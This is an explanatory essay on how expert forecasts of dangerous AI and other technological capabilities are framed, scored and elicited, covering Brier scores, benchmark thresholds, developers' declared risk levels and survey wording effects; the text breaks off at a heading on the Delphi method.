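# How well experts forecast dangerous technological capabilities

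## What these forecasts claim and how they are scored

Forecasts of dangerous technological capabilities are estimates of when a technology will let people do something that could cause mass harm. Governments have asked experts to forecast rival states' first atomic bombs, and AI developers now ask about systems that might help a beginner engineer a pathogen. In 2025 an AI system passed a virology test that most surveyed experts had expected AI to pass only after 2030. The forecast appears to have been wrong, but how wrong depends on exactly which event the experts were predicting and how much probability they gave to its happening earlier.

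Such forecasts usually come from expert elicitation, a planned procedure for getting quantified judgements, with their uncertainty, from people who know a subject. It differs from asking an adviser for an opinion because the organiser fixes the question, the form of the answer and the method of combining answers before anyone replies.

A dangerous capability is something a technology lets people do that could cause mass harm, whether or not anyone does it. A capability threshold is the stated level of performance at which the capability counts as reached. That level is often vague. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI has undertaken to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, and Anthropic to identify models that "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction. Neither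 phrase contains a number, and the companies measure progress towards their thresholds in incompatible ways. Many older forecasts were vague too. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that many forecasts reaching ten years or more ahead were too imprecise for anyone to judge their accuracy.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a tool than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Vaccaro and colleagues propose expressing it as the performance of people working with AI divided by the performance of people working without it, so 1 means the AI added nothing and 5 means people did five times as well. They want every study to test people alone with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone test shows whether the people using the AI contributed anything or only passed on its output.

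The ratio is 5 whether success rises from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%, though the second is a much larger absolute increase. If nobody succeeds unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning sign that the tool has made a new kind of actor capable. Uplift also depends on what people would use instead, so better search engines would lower an AI model's uplift even if the model stayed the same. Since nobody can ethically run the harmful task itself, researchers measure uplift on safe substitutes, which do not always predict performance on the real task.

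### Four dates that people confuse

"When will AI be able to do this?" can ask for at least four dates.

The earliest date for a capability is usually its first demonstration, when a system does the task once, often under conditions its makers chose. A second date is when the system performs reliably, succeeding on most attempts, including on problems not chosen to suit it. A third is when people with little training can use the system to do what they could not do before, and this is the date that matters for uplift. A fourth is when someone's use of the capability harms people.

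Engineering largely determines how long a demonstrated capability takes to become reliable. Use by beginners also depends on price, access, safeguards and how much of the work requires manual skill that can't be learned from text. Harm requires someone who wants to cause it, and may never occur. These stages may also occur out of order, because a skilled group could do damage with an unreliable system long before a beginner could use it at all. If a given harm requires the capability, the probability of the harm by 2035 cannot exceed the probability that the capability exists by 2035. A panel whose answers break this rule has misread one of the questions.

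Forecasts of general AI progress show how widely answers can vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates technical capability from operational deployment and from the transformation of society. It cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires economic deployment, was 2116. The wording of the questions probably accounts for part of this 69-year gap, since Sarma and colleagues note that framing alone can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years within a single definition. The gap is therefore not a reliable measure of how long the researchers think deployment will take. The report also finds that even when definitions are settled,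 people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

The virology test concerns the first two dates at most. A system passes it by answering a set of questions well. Forecasters need to predict separately whether a beginner does better with the system's help in a wet lab, where people handle biological materials by hand.

### Probabilities, medians and ranges

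Forecasters state dates in three common forms, all of which describe the same underlying thing, a spread of probability over time.

The simplest forecast gives a probability by a given year, such as "a 20% chance by the end of 2030". A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It is not the single most likely year, nor a prediction that the event will happen then. A 5th-to-95th percentile range shows how much earlier or later the forecaster thinks the event might come. If a forecaster's 5th percentile is two years from now, the median ten years and the 95th percentile forty, that forecaster sees a 5% chance that the capability arrives within two years, a 50% chance that it arrives within ten, and a 5% chance that it takes more than forty or never arrives.

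Forecast dates are harder to interpret when a forecaster thinks the capability may never arrive. Someone who sees a 40% chance of that can still give a median date but not a 95th percentile, because the cumulative probability stops at 60%. If the organiser asks for dates "assuming it happens", the same person will give much earlier ones, and a reader who misses the condition will think the forecaster expects the capability sooner than they do.

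Suppose the capability arrives in year four. The forecaster's median was six years too late, but that alone does not show that the forecast was bad. Someone with a median of ten years might have put 25% on arrival within four years, which allows for what happened, or 1%, which almost rules it out. A report that gives only medians makes these two forecasts look identical. Because a median puts half the probability on earlier dates, good medians should be too late about half the time, at least for events that eventually happen on a schedule the forecaster could not foresee.

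When a survey reports that "the median expert said 2030", that year is usually the median of the experts' individual medians. The spread of those medians measures how much the experts disagree, not how unsure each expert is. If ten experts all gave 2030 as their median, a chart of their answers would show a single spike at 2030, even if every one of them thought 2026 and 2050 quite possible.

### Calibration and the Brier score

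Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a meteorologist is well calibrated, it rains on about seven in ten of the days given a 70% chance of rain. One dry day doesn't show that a 70% forecast was wrong, so calibration has to be checked over a series of forecasts. When forecasters give date ranges, about nine in ten of the true dates should fall between their 5th and 95th percentiles.

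To measure calibration, an analyst groups forecasts by stated probability, finds how often the events in each group happened, and averages the squared gaps between the two. The result depends on how the analyst weights and groups the forecasts. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* first had to reweight its data, because some questions had attracted up to twenty times more forecasts than others and would have dominated the result. It then reported a miscalibration figure of 0.0043 with forecasts grouped to the nearest percentage point, and 0.0015 with forecasts grouped in steps of five. The square roots of these figures give typical gaps of about 6.6 and 3.9 percentage points. The second gap is smaller because coarser groups average out more of the noise. Some elicitation procedures weight experts by their calibration, so these choices can affect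 whose opinion counts.

A larger weakness of calibration is that a forecast can be well calibrated but uninformative. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, by the economics blogger Decker (2026), illustrates this with sport. In a league without draws, a market that gives every team a 50% chance in every match is perfectly calibrated but useless for predicting who will win. A market that gives one team a 100% chance in each match and is wrong 1% of the time is slightly less well calibrated but far more useful.

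The Brier score picks up the difference. Count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtract that from the stated probability, and square the result. For an event that happened, a forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and a forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, 1 is total confidence in the wrong answer, and saying 50% to everything earns 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles every figure, so it is worth checking which version a report uses.)

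Averaged over many questions, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + difficulty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap described above. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster separated events that happened from events that did not. Difficulty depends only on how often the events happened, and is greatest when half of them did. In Decker's league, the difficulty is 0.25 for both markets. The 50% market has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination, so it scores 0.25. The confident market has a miscalibration of 0.0001 and a discrimination of 0.2401, so it scores 0.01.

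Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because some questions are harder to forecast than others. A forecaster who knows the exact chance of each event will still average 0.21 if every event has a 30% chance. A forecaster who knows little can score 0.02 if every outcome is nearly certain.

### How little one event shows

In the earlier example, the event happened, so the 30% forecast scored better than the 10% forecast. But if the true chance was 10%, the person who forecast 10% would do better over many such questions, with an average score of 0.09 against 0.13. They would score worse each time the event happened, but would more than make up the difference on the nine in ten questions where it didn't.

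If the questions are independent and each has a true chance of 10%, it takes about 36 of them to tell these two apart, in the sense that the expected difference in average score is twice its standard error. Elicitations on dangerous capabilities seldom have close to that many resolved questions, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The questions are also not independent. If AI systems improve faster than a panel expected, its forecasts for mathematics, programming and virology will all be too late, and those three misses will provide little more information than one.

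A single outcome is usually too little evidence to dismiss a panel because a capability arrived earlier than it forecast, or to trust a pundit because of one famous success. An outcome is most informative when a forecaster had called it almost impossible. If something happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, it is fair to suspect that the forecaster misunderstood the subject rather than that they were unlucky.

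### Simple baselines

A forecast's score is informative only when compared with the score of a simple alternative. Two alternatives are enough for most cases. One is "no change", in which the world stays as it is and no threshold is crossed before the deadline. The other is "continued trend", which extends the recent trend line.

For rare events, always predicting "no change" scores surprisingly well. Suppose there are a hundred yearly questions on whether some country will test its first nuclear weapon, and one resolves yes. Answering 0% every time, which takes no expertise, earns a Brier score of 0.01. An expert who scores 0.02 has done worse, even though that score looks excellent. The choice of countries also matters. *Long range subjective probability (2016)* points out that nobody needed to be a geopolitical genius to see that Pakistan and North Korea posed greater proliferation risks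 than Ireland or Iceland. It recommends moderately difficult questions about things that change slowly, such as borders and nuclear proliferation, where experts can do better than others but aren't guaranteed to.

In AI, by contrast, "no change" is a weak baseline because scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, tend to rise from one model to the next. The trend line is harder to beat. Experts do not always beat simple baselines. In tournaments on social trends, social scientists' forecasts were on average no more accurate than historical averages, random walks or straight-line projections, although those with expertise in the particular subject did better. Analysts often report the comparison as a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the baseline's. An expert with a Brier score of 0.15 against a baseline of 0.20 has a skill score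 of 0.25, and a negative skill score means the baseline was more accurate.

### Too late and too early

The Brier score penalises errors in both directions equally, but the people who commission these forecasts have to weigh them differently. If a forecast puts a dangerous capability too late, the capability arrives before the safeguards do. If a forecast puts it too early, the harm is real but mostly recoverable. The government or company spends money sooner than it needed to, may restrict useful research for some years, and finds people more sceptical of its next warning.

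Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a model that helps a malicious user cross a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm, so a study should have enough participants for at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety. They also object to reporting "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, since a small study will miss most real differences.

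Under a rule from weather forecasting, precautions are worth taking when the probability of an event exceeds their cost divided by the loss they would prevent. If safeguards cost one unit and would prevent a loss of twenty, the threshold is 5%. An expert who forecasts 2% when the true probability is 10% would therefore lead a client to wrongly forgo the safeguards. Forecasting 60% when the true probability is 40% wouldn't change the decision. Yet this second error worsens the expected Brier score by 0.04, about six times as much as the first, which worsens it by 0.0064. A panel can therefore have an excellent average score and still mislead its client when probabilities are near the threshold.

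It is better for experts to give their honest probabilities and let the client decide how much risk to accept. If experts move their dates earlier to be safe and the client then applies a cautious rule as well, the caution is counted twice and nobody can tell how much there is in total.

### A million resolved questions

The largest test of calibration so far, by a team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University, appeared in the journal PNAS in October 2026. It covers the forecasting platform Metaculus, where people state probabilities directly, and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, by the economist Tabarrok (2026), reproduces the abstract, which describes about one million resolved contracts and questions from four platforms, in twelve domains, with horizons from hours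 to years. Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

The abstract also mentions systematic errors in "highly consequential areas". According to the NEWSru.co.il news report *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the platforms erred by overestimating the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimating those of events involving elections. According to the same report, calibration was already visible after the first quarter of a contract's life. Accuracy kept improving after that, mainly because participants got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

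This is good evidence that large crowds can produce well-calibrated probabilities, and it answers sceptics who think numbers like "30%" are meaningless. Decker's complaint applies, since a forecast can be calibrated without being informative, but he also compared Brier scores and found that the markets consistently beat other forecasts except those of sports bookmakers.

It is weaker evidence about a panel of virologists predicting when a threshold ten years away will be crossed, because traders get quick and repeated feedback and the panel gets almost none. Good average calibration can also hide differences between subjects and time horizons. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom (2026)*, a study of the markets Kalshi and Polymarket, finds that calibration varies with both, and the study's longest category for time remaining is "one month or more". The technology bias also doesn't show which way experts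 on dangerous capabilities will err, since the crowds expected too much of technology while the experts surveyed about the virology test expected too little.

Collections of resolved questions can also make forecasters seem to have set their probabilities too low. A question such as "will this happen before 2035?" resolves as yes on the day the event occurs, but it cannot resolve as no until 2035. A collection made before then includes events that have already happened but none that fail to happen by the deadline. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events (2025)* measures this effect in 435,259 Metaculus forecasts about 2,018 events. Only 35 of those events had happened before a scheduled date that was still in the future, but including them raised the frequency of events, at given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

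The remedy is to leave out every question whose scheduled date has not yet passed, even if its outcome is already known. This would remove much of the available record of long-range AI forecasts, including the virology test. A pass in 2025 could show that a forecast of "after 2030" was wrong, but nothing could show that it was right until 2030 was over.

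## Writing a question whose answer can be dated

A forecast of when a technology will become "dangerous" can be scored only if the question replaces that word with an observable event. Resolving a forecasting question means settling it by stating what happened, under rules fixed in advance. A resolvable question therefore names an event, a deadline, and the person or document that will settle it. Questions about AI and biology can use four kinds of event, and the easiest to date tend to be the furthest from harm.

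| Yardstick | Example of a question | What settles the date | How close it is to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Will an AI system outscore the average expert on a named virology test? | A published score, often on the day of a model's release | Distant: the system answers questions and nobody handles biological materials |
| Declared risk level | Will a named developer place a model at its "High" level for biology? | The developer's announcement | Unclear: the level describes help to beginners, but a developer can adopt it without proof |
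| Controlled trial | Will beginners with AI outperform beginners with the internet in a wet lab, by a stated margin? | The trial's results, often months after the work | Closer: it measures what people do, though on a safe substitute task |
| Real-world event | Will an attack in which AI helped kill more than a stated number of people? | An investigation, if it can establish what part AI played | This is the harm itself |

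### Benchmark scores

The date of a benchmark score is usually on record, but people can disagree about which score counts as a pass. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 treats that average as the score worth noting. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.) OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. A model that scored 25% would therefore pass by Anthropic's standard but not by OpenAI's.

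How a company runs the test can also change the answer. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and they probably don't matter for judging risk. But a question about whether Opus 5 would reach 58% would resolve as yes on the old version and no on the new one.

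Safety training creates another ambiguity, because models refuse to answer some of the questions. On a 60-question test of practical know-how, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with refusals counted as failures and 90% with refusals counted as successes. OpenAI's threshold is 80%, so the counting rule alone decides whether the model crossed it. (OpenAI counts refusals as successes, to be cautious.)

Scores can also change after publication. In July 2025 OpenAI lowered its o3 model's score on a different laboratory test, after further efforts to exclude answers the model might have found online. The original score was 43%, just above the median expert's 42%, and the revised score was below the median expert's. Anyone who had already resolved "will a model beat the median expert?" as yes would have had to reverse the decision or let a wrong answer stand.

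Long-range questions may outlast the tests they depend on. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that scores get too close to the maximum to distinguish one model from another. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests it uses to measure help to beginners. A ten-year question about a benchmark needs a rule for how to resolve it if people stop running the benchmark.

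### Trials and real-world events

A randomised controlled trial assigns people to groups at random, so that a difference in results can be attributed to the treatment, here access to AI. It comes much closer to measuring uplift than a benchmark does, but someone has to fund and run it. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the trials take a lot of effort and are unlikely to change its assessment.

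Trials also give only a rough date for a capability. If beginners succeed with a model's help, the capability existed by the time of the trial and perhaps long before. If they fail, the capability may still exist, because the trial was too small to detect it or because developers released better models while it was under way. A forecast of a trial result combines a prediction that AI will provide the uplift with a prediction that someone will run a large enough trial before the deadline. An expert who answers 20% might be confident of the uplift and doubtful only about the trial.

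Forecasters can be asked about a real-world event directly, without a substitute task. A rival's first atomic bomb was an unusually convenient event to ask about because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. An attacker's use of AI is much easier to hide, and investigators might confirm an attack without ever learning whether a model helped. Such attacks are also rare, and a decade could pass without one even if the capability existed the whole time. If the question does resolve as yes, the answer comes too late for the client.

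### Declared risk levels

A developer's declared risk level looks like a good compromise, since the declaration has an exact date and the level's definition mentions harm. OpenAI's "High" level for biology covers models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In July 2025 the company applied it to ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out multi-step tasks. Anyone who had forecast "High by the end of 2025" could claim to have been right.

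But OpenAI had not shown that the model met the definition. It wrote in the *ChatGPT agent system card* that it lacked "definitive evidence" of this and was taking a precautionary approach. In its tests, OpenAI found the new model no better than its predecessors at virology troubleshooting. Seven outside experts, who each spent three to five hours with the model, thought it could substantially help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

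OpenAI justified the High level by arguing that earlier models had been close to the threshold, each new one was slightly better, and enough small steps would eventually cross it. This is a sound argument for switching on safeguards, but it doesn't establish when models gained the capability, because it doesn't identify which step crossed the threshold.

Anthropic had made a similar decision two months earlier, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against misuse of a model and theft of its weights, the numbers that make it work. The capability threshold for ASL-3 is the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model required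 these safeguards, but could no longer rule it out. Its policy calls for the stronger safeguards when a model reaches the threshold or when the company has not established that the model is far enough below it. The May date therefore marks when Anthropic could no longer establish that its model was far enough below the threshold. The company also reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further testing showed that the model had not crossed the threshold.

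Readers easily miss the distinction. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported OpenAI's precaution as a warning and presented the definition of the High level as OpenAI's finding about the model. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had.

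The companies' later documents are harder to classify. OpenAI repeated its 2025 wording for GPT-5. In September 2026 it wrote that GPT-6 Astra "reaches" the High level in biology, but also that it was treating the model as High as a precaution and that wet-lab studies might change this conclusion. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having the capability, under a threshold by then called CB-1. In September, in the summary of its next system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did have the capability, but in the detailed section it wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes. Someone resolving a question could find support for both yes and no in either company's September document.

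OpenAI's announcements about cybersecurity were clearer. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it could not rule out capabilities at its "Critical" level, and in September it said that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold. Forecasters could have been asked when either announcement would come. For biology, neither company has yet stated plainly that a model meets its threshold without qualifying the statement elsewhere in the same document.

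Declared levels have two further weaknesses. First, the developer may both make the forecast and decide whether it came true. Fortune (2025) reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's head of safety systems expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level, and a month later the prediction came true by the company's own decision. Second, developers can rewrite the levels. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, so a question based on the 2025 threshold no longer has an exact equivalent. Declared levels are reasonable for predicting when a company will tighten its safeguards but poorly suited to dating uplift.

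### How wording moves the answer

Experts can also give very different dates for nearly the same event. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023 and deliberately worded similar questions differently for different people. The survey's forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years.

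Grace and colleagues told both groups to "think feasibility, not adoption", and asked both about machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. This contradicts Sarma and colleagues, who say the later date, for full automation, also requires economic deployment. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than the other milestone. The researchers surveyed put it decades later, as they had in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

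Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differed. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about real jobs may have made full automation seem more remote. Some people may have pictured physical work only when asked about occupations, or thought about adoption despite the instruction not to.

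Counted from 2023, the date for occupations is nearly four times as far off as the date for tasks. Researchers saw a 10% chance by 2037 for occupations and by 2027 for tasks. That gap is only ten years, but the ratio is similar, so for clients who care mainly about early arrival, the wording matters about as much in proportion.

The form of the answer also had a large effect. Half the researchers gave the probability that a milestone would be reached within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that outperform people at every task, the 50% point was 34 years away for those asked for probabilities and 17 for those asked for years. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The headline date of 2047 therefore combines estimates of about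 2057 and about 2040.

That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the headline date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift may still be informative, because the wording stayed almost the same and any constant bias would largely cancel out, so its direction deserves more trust than the date itself.

Probabilities of catastrophe shift in the same way. Researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Others gave a median of 10% when asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more probable. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold between versions of the question, and were much lower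 when people saw example odds of other unlikely events. They count such effects as evidence against the accuracy of even the combined forecasts. Adding more respondents would not help, because averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares.

### Questions that a panel will settle

A question can be clear to the people answering it and still be impossible to settle. For 39 specific tasks, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. A task could meet this definition years before anyone demonstrated it. An organiser can avoid this problem by asking people to predict what a panel of experts will say when the time comes.

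The Forecasting Research Institute does this for some questions in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025. It described three futures for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. It asked what percentage of panel members in December 2030 would choose each one as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress and 28% would choose slow progress.

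The first version of the institute's report presented these figures as probabilities, as if the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes is a different quantity, and the institute corrected the text in November 2025.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens, and expects 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. A second expert, who thinks rapid progress is impossible but expects a quarter of the panel to choose it anyway, would answer 25%. Their answers are almost identical, although one gives rapid progress a 20% chance and the other gives it none. The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores by squared error, so the first expert's best answer is the mean, 24%. Under absolute error, it would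 be the median, 10%.

The correction fixed the description of the results, but it couldn't establish which question people thought they had answered. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenarios, and at least one respondent admitted misreading it. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and someone who expected less than that still had to count it as the best match.

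The institute had good reasons for involving a panel. It wanted answers it could eventually score, and people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. A panel's verdict also depends less on any one stubborn member. The mistake affected one of the eighteen questions and did not change the report's other main findings. The institute could have avoided most of the problem by also asking experts for their own probabilities.

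Panels of judges could be useful for vague thresholds such as "significantly help", but forecasters must then predict how the judges will decide as well as how the technology will develop.

### Conditional questions

A client often wants the answer to a conditional question, such as how much the risk of a man-made epidemic would rise if AI matched expert virologists on a test. The Forecasting Research Institute has put such questions to biologists and to superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because officials can't tell from a plain forecast of 20% whether anything they do would change it.

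Conditional questions are hard to score. If the condition is never met, the organiser has to cancel the question. If it is met, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the rise in risk that the question was meant to estimate remains untested.

This problem is worse when the harm is rare. Suppose AI passes the test, and one expert then puts the yearly risk of an epidemic at 3% while another puts it at 1%. A year without an epidemic is very weak evidence for the lower estimate, because the chance of such a year was 97% under the first estimate and 99% under the second. Ten such years would reduce the odds in favour of the first expert by less than a fifth.

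A conditional probability also reflects more than the effect of the condition. Someone told that AI will pass a virology test next year may infer that AI is improving quickly at everything, and raise their risk estimate for reasons that have little to do with virology. Similarly, experts might estimate a higher risk "if governments restrict AI models" only because governments are more likely to impose restrictions when they see danger.

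Organisers can at least check that the answers fit together. If an expert gives a 40% chance that AI passes the test, a 3% risk if it does and a 1% risk if it doesn't, the overall risk must be 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 1% = 1.8%. An expert who separately gives an overall risk of 1% has made a mistake somewhere, and the organiser can ask about it immediately.

### Checks on a question's wording

- Would two people who disagree about AI still agree, on the deadline, about what had happened?
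- If the question uses a benchmark, does it fix the version, the passing score and the treatment of refusals?
- If it uses a declared risk level, does a precautionary declaration count?
- If it concerns uplift, does it state who the users are, what they would use instead of AI, and how large a difference counts?
- What happens if the test disappears, nobody runs the trial, or the developer rewrites its levels?
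- Have some experts given years and others probabilities, and will the report show both sets of answers?
- If a panel will settle the question, have the experts also given their own probability of the event?
- If the question is conditional, does the condition have its own deadline, and have the experts said how likely it is?

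## Choosing the experts and questioning them

Nobody may be qualified to answer some forecasting questions. M. Granger Morgan, an engineering and policy professor at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) partly to distinguish topics where experts know enough to make predictions from those where they don't. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a set of slides that draws on the paper, Morgan adds that doubt should grow as a question moves away from natural science and tested models towards human behaviour. A forecast of AI uplift involves both natural science and human behaviour. Virologists may know which laboratory steps beginners fail at, but they have no special insight into when a company will release a model or who will get access to it.

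Morgan also warns that elicitation is neither cheap nor easy, and that it doesn't replace research. The 2014 paper recommends it only when the best available research isn't enough to support a timely decision. A client who can wait for a controlled trial of uplift should probably pay for one.

### Whom to ask

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) point out that to make forecasts, experts must not only know their subject but also apply that knowledge to unfamiliar situations and express it in numbers. Their test suggests that credentials are a poor guide to who can do this. In 2016 they asked 76 people, mostly ecologists, to forecast measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and starfish density, and compared the forecasts with what monitoring agencies later recorded. Years of experience, self-rated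 expertise, employer and academic title did not predict accuracy.

Recommendations from colleagues were little better, and nobody had recommended the most accurate participants. The experts that participants named included more than twice as many men as women, but a typical woman's 80% confidence ranges contained the truth 81% of the time, compared with only 61% for a typical man. The women's ranges were slightly wider.

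Nearly everyone in the study had some subject knowledge, so these results don't show that it is useless. *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) describes an experiment with computing staff and naval personnel, whose estimates improved over successive rounds on questions from their own field but got worse on other questions. It also reports, however, that expertise helps more in assessing the present than in predicting change.

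Specialists from one narrow field tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge. If a panel includes only virologists, for example, they might all make the same mistaken assumption about AI. Rowe and Wright recommend choosing experts whose combined knowledge covers the whole problem, and Burgman (2026), in *Risk and expert judgment*, recommends mixing ages, genders, backgrounds and styles of thinking.

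Such a panel can be small. Rowe and Wright suggest 5 to 20 people, and Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, suggest 4 to 10, plus a few spares in case some drop out. In the reef study, the pooled answers of all 58 people who finished were no more accurate than those of the average group of five to nine. A survey of thousands can show what a profession believes, but its size is not a reason to trust its forecast more. Morgan chooses experts to cover every major school of thought, so the share of a panel that holds a view is a poor guide to how common the view is in the field.

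People with a stake in a forecast are often the best informed. Employees of AI companies may have used models that nobody outside has seen, but their employers can gain or lose from the forecast. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Experts can also have a stake in their own past work. Morgan usually brings a junior colleague to interviews who has recently reviewed the literature and has no reputation to defend. The colleague can point out when an answer conflicts with published results. Sometimes the expert has forgotten those results, but more often the expert knows them and explains why they are unreliable.

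Relying on volunteers introduces a different bias, because people who already worry about a risk are more willing to spend hours answering questions about it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and they acknowledge that those who volunteered may be more concerned than the wider profession.

Superforecasters are used to stating probabilities and having them scored, but without domain knowledge they may not see why a particular technical step is hard. Saeri and colleagues preferred domain experts for this reason, though they note that domain experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* also favours people who know the subject over people trained in statistics, so the organiser has to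 teach the experts how to state probabilities.

Even well-chosen experts will be asked some questions outside their knowledge. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a paper on two flame retardants, the experts complained that they could not answer "I don't know", although they could mark an answer "very low confidence".

### How good experts give bad answers

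Morgan illustrates the problem by asking a colleague how long the drive to the airport could take. The colleague says 45 minutes at most. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a 60-minute trip that made him miss a flight, and raises his maximum to 65 minutes. He had not thought of that trip when he gave his first answer.

Psychologists call this reliance on whatever comes easily to mind the availability heuristic. A related error is anchoring, in which people start from one number and adjust too little. An expert who first names 2035 as the most likely date tends to put the earliest and latest dates too close to it, so Morgan asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last.

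Both habits lead to overconfidence, which here means giving ranges that are too narrow. Morgan reports overconfidence across 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions. Physicists can be overconfident too. For over two decades, the error ranges on the recommended value for the speed of light did not include today's best measurement.

Asking experts for verbal estimates is no more reliable than asking for numbers, because experts can use the same word for very different probabilities. When members of a scientific advisory committee at the US Environmental Protection Agency gave the lowest probability they would call "likely", their answers differed by a factor of about ten thousand.

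Depending on how the organiser runs the exercise, experts may also defer to a senior or forceful colleague, or answer a different question from the one the organiser meant. The four common procedures differ mainly in how much contact they allow between experts. Contact can correct misunderstandings of the question, but it can also encourage deference.

| Procedure | Do experts see each other's answers? | Do they discuss them? | How does the final answer emerge? |
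|---|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | No | No | The organiser averages the answers or takes the median |
| Delphi | Yes, anonymously | Only through written comments | The organiser averages the last round or takes its median |
| IDEA | Yes, anonymously | Yes, with a facilitator | The organiser averages private second estimates |
| SHELF | Yes | Yes, in a meeting | The group agrees on one distribution |

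### The one-off survey

In a one-off survey, each expert answers alone, so nobody can defer to a famous colleague. A large survey can also give different people different wordings of the same question, as Grace and colleagues did. But someone who misreads a question never finds out, and nobody challenges a range that is too narrow.

Averaging separate answers still helps a good deal. In the first round of the reef study, the typical individual had an error score of 0.042, where zero is perfect, and the typical group average scored 0.032. Feedback, discussion and a second round of estimates brought the group score down to 0.027. About two-thirds of the total improvement therefore came from averaging the answers people gave before seeing anyone else's.

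### Delphi

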